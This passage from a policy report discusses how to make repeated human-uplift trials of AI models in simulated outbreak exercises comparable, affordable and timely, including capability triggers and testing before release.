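Changing the scenario prevents both kinds of learning but makes the scores hard to compare, because the scenarios may differ in difficulty. Every repetition therefore needs its own teams without AI. Suppose 60% of teams with the AI system succeed in the first exercise and 75% in the second, which uses a new scenario and a newer model. If the success rate without AI also rose, from 30% to 50%, the second scenario may have been easier, and the measured gain from AI fell from 30 to 25 points. With 39 teams in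 each group, each gain could be wrong by about 20 points in either direction, so the organisers still couldn't conclude that the true gain had fallen.

Poor record-keeping also makes these exercises harder to repeat. In 2023 GAO recommended that the US Department of Defense manage its wargame data better and assess its use of internal and outside wargame providers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* describes barriers that still kept people from reading reports on past games. New organisers can't repeat a scenario without the original rules and materials.

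### Making exercises repeatable

Organisers can start by building reusable parts, such as the fictional service's network, its ordinary outbreak data and the forms for judges. TOPOFF 3's sponsor spent $3.5 million, or 16% of its total spending, on computer systems and the mock television network, the kinds of things later exercises could reuse. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends shared platforms to spread the cost of testing AI with people. The savings depend on someone maintaining the parts and documenting how they work.

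Results would be easier to compare if the handoff, time limit and marking standard stayed the same while the disease, region and history of the service changed. The organisers could prepare several versions of the false data and assign them to teams at random. Each new exercise would reuse one version from the previous exercise to show whether the new versions were harder. With 39 teams divided among three versions, however, only 13 would receive each, which is enough to detect only a large difference in difficulty. Simulated players could help screen the versions beforehand.

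Frequent small tests would keep the evidence more current. According to the NAVSEA website, the US Naval War College holds more than 50 wargames a year, from simple seminars to complex computer-assisted games. A permanent institution can therefore run games often, though few of these would resemble a controlled AI trial. METR proposes in-depth trials about every six months to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers use on each new model. Two one-handoff tests a year would cost $3.7 million in players' time with 40-hour tasks, or about $750,000 with one-day tasks. A test of the whole chain might take place every few years.

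Organisers should keep these tests small by limiting the number of steps, not the number of teams. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gave novices either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone, but it was too small to produce a statistically significant result. Repeating a test of that size every month would produce many uncertain results, which organisers could combine only if the model and the task stayed the same.

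Organisers could use a capability trigger to decide when to run a larger exercise. For example, they might give every new model the false outbreak data and schedule a human trial when the model alone produces a usable story in 10 of 20 attempts. This would save money while models are clearly too weak. The trigger has to test the handoff between domains, because single-domain scores can miss an improvement there. METR notes that models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks that developers once used to rule out danger.

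A developer could choose a trigger threshold that its next model is unlikely to reach, so an outside body should set it. If organisers started planning only after a model crossed the threshold, they might finish a year too late, so they should prepare the scenario and contracts in advance. They should also hold a test on a fixed date even if no model has crossed the threshold. METR recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since recent safeguards probably took months to develop.

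Testing after release is reasonable only if the developer can still restrict the model. METR limits its six-monthly proposal mainly to such cases, where a company can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. Developers can't recall model weights once anyone can download them, so the handoff test for those models has to come before release, even if this delays the release.
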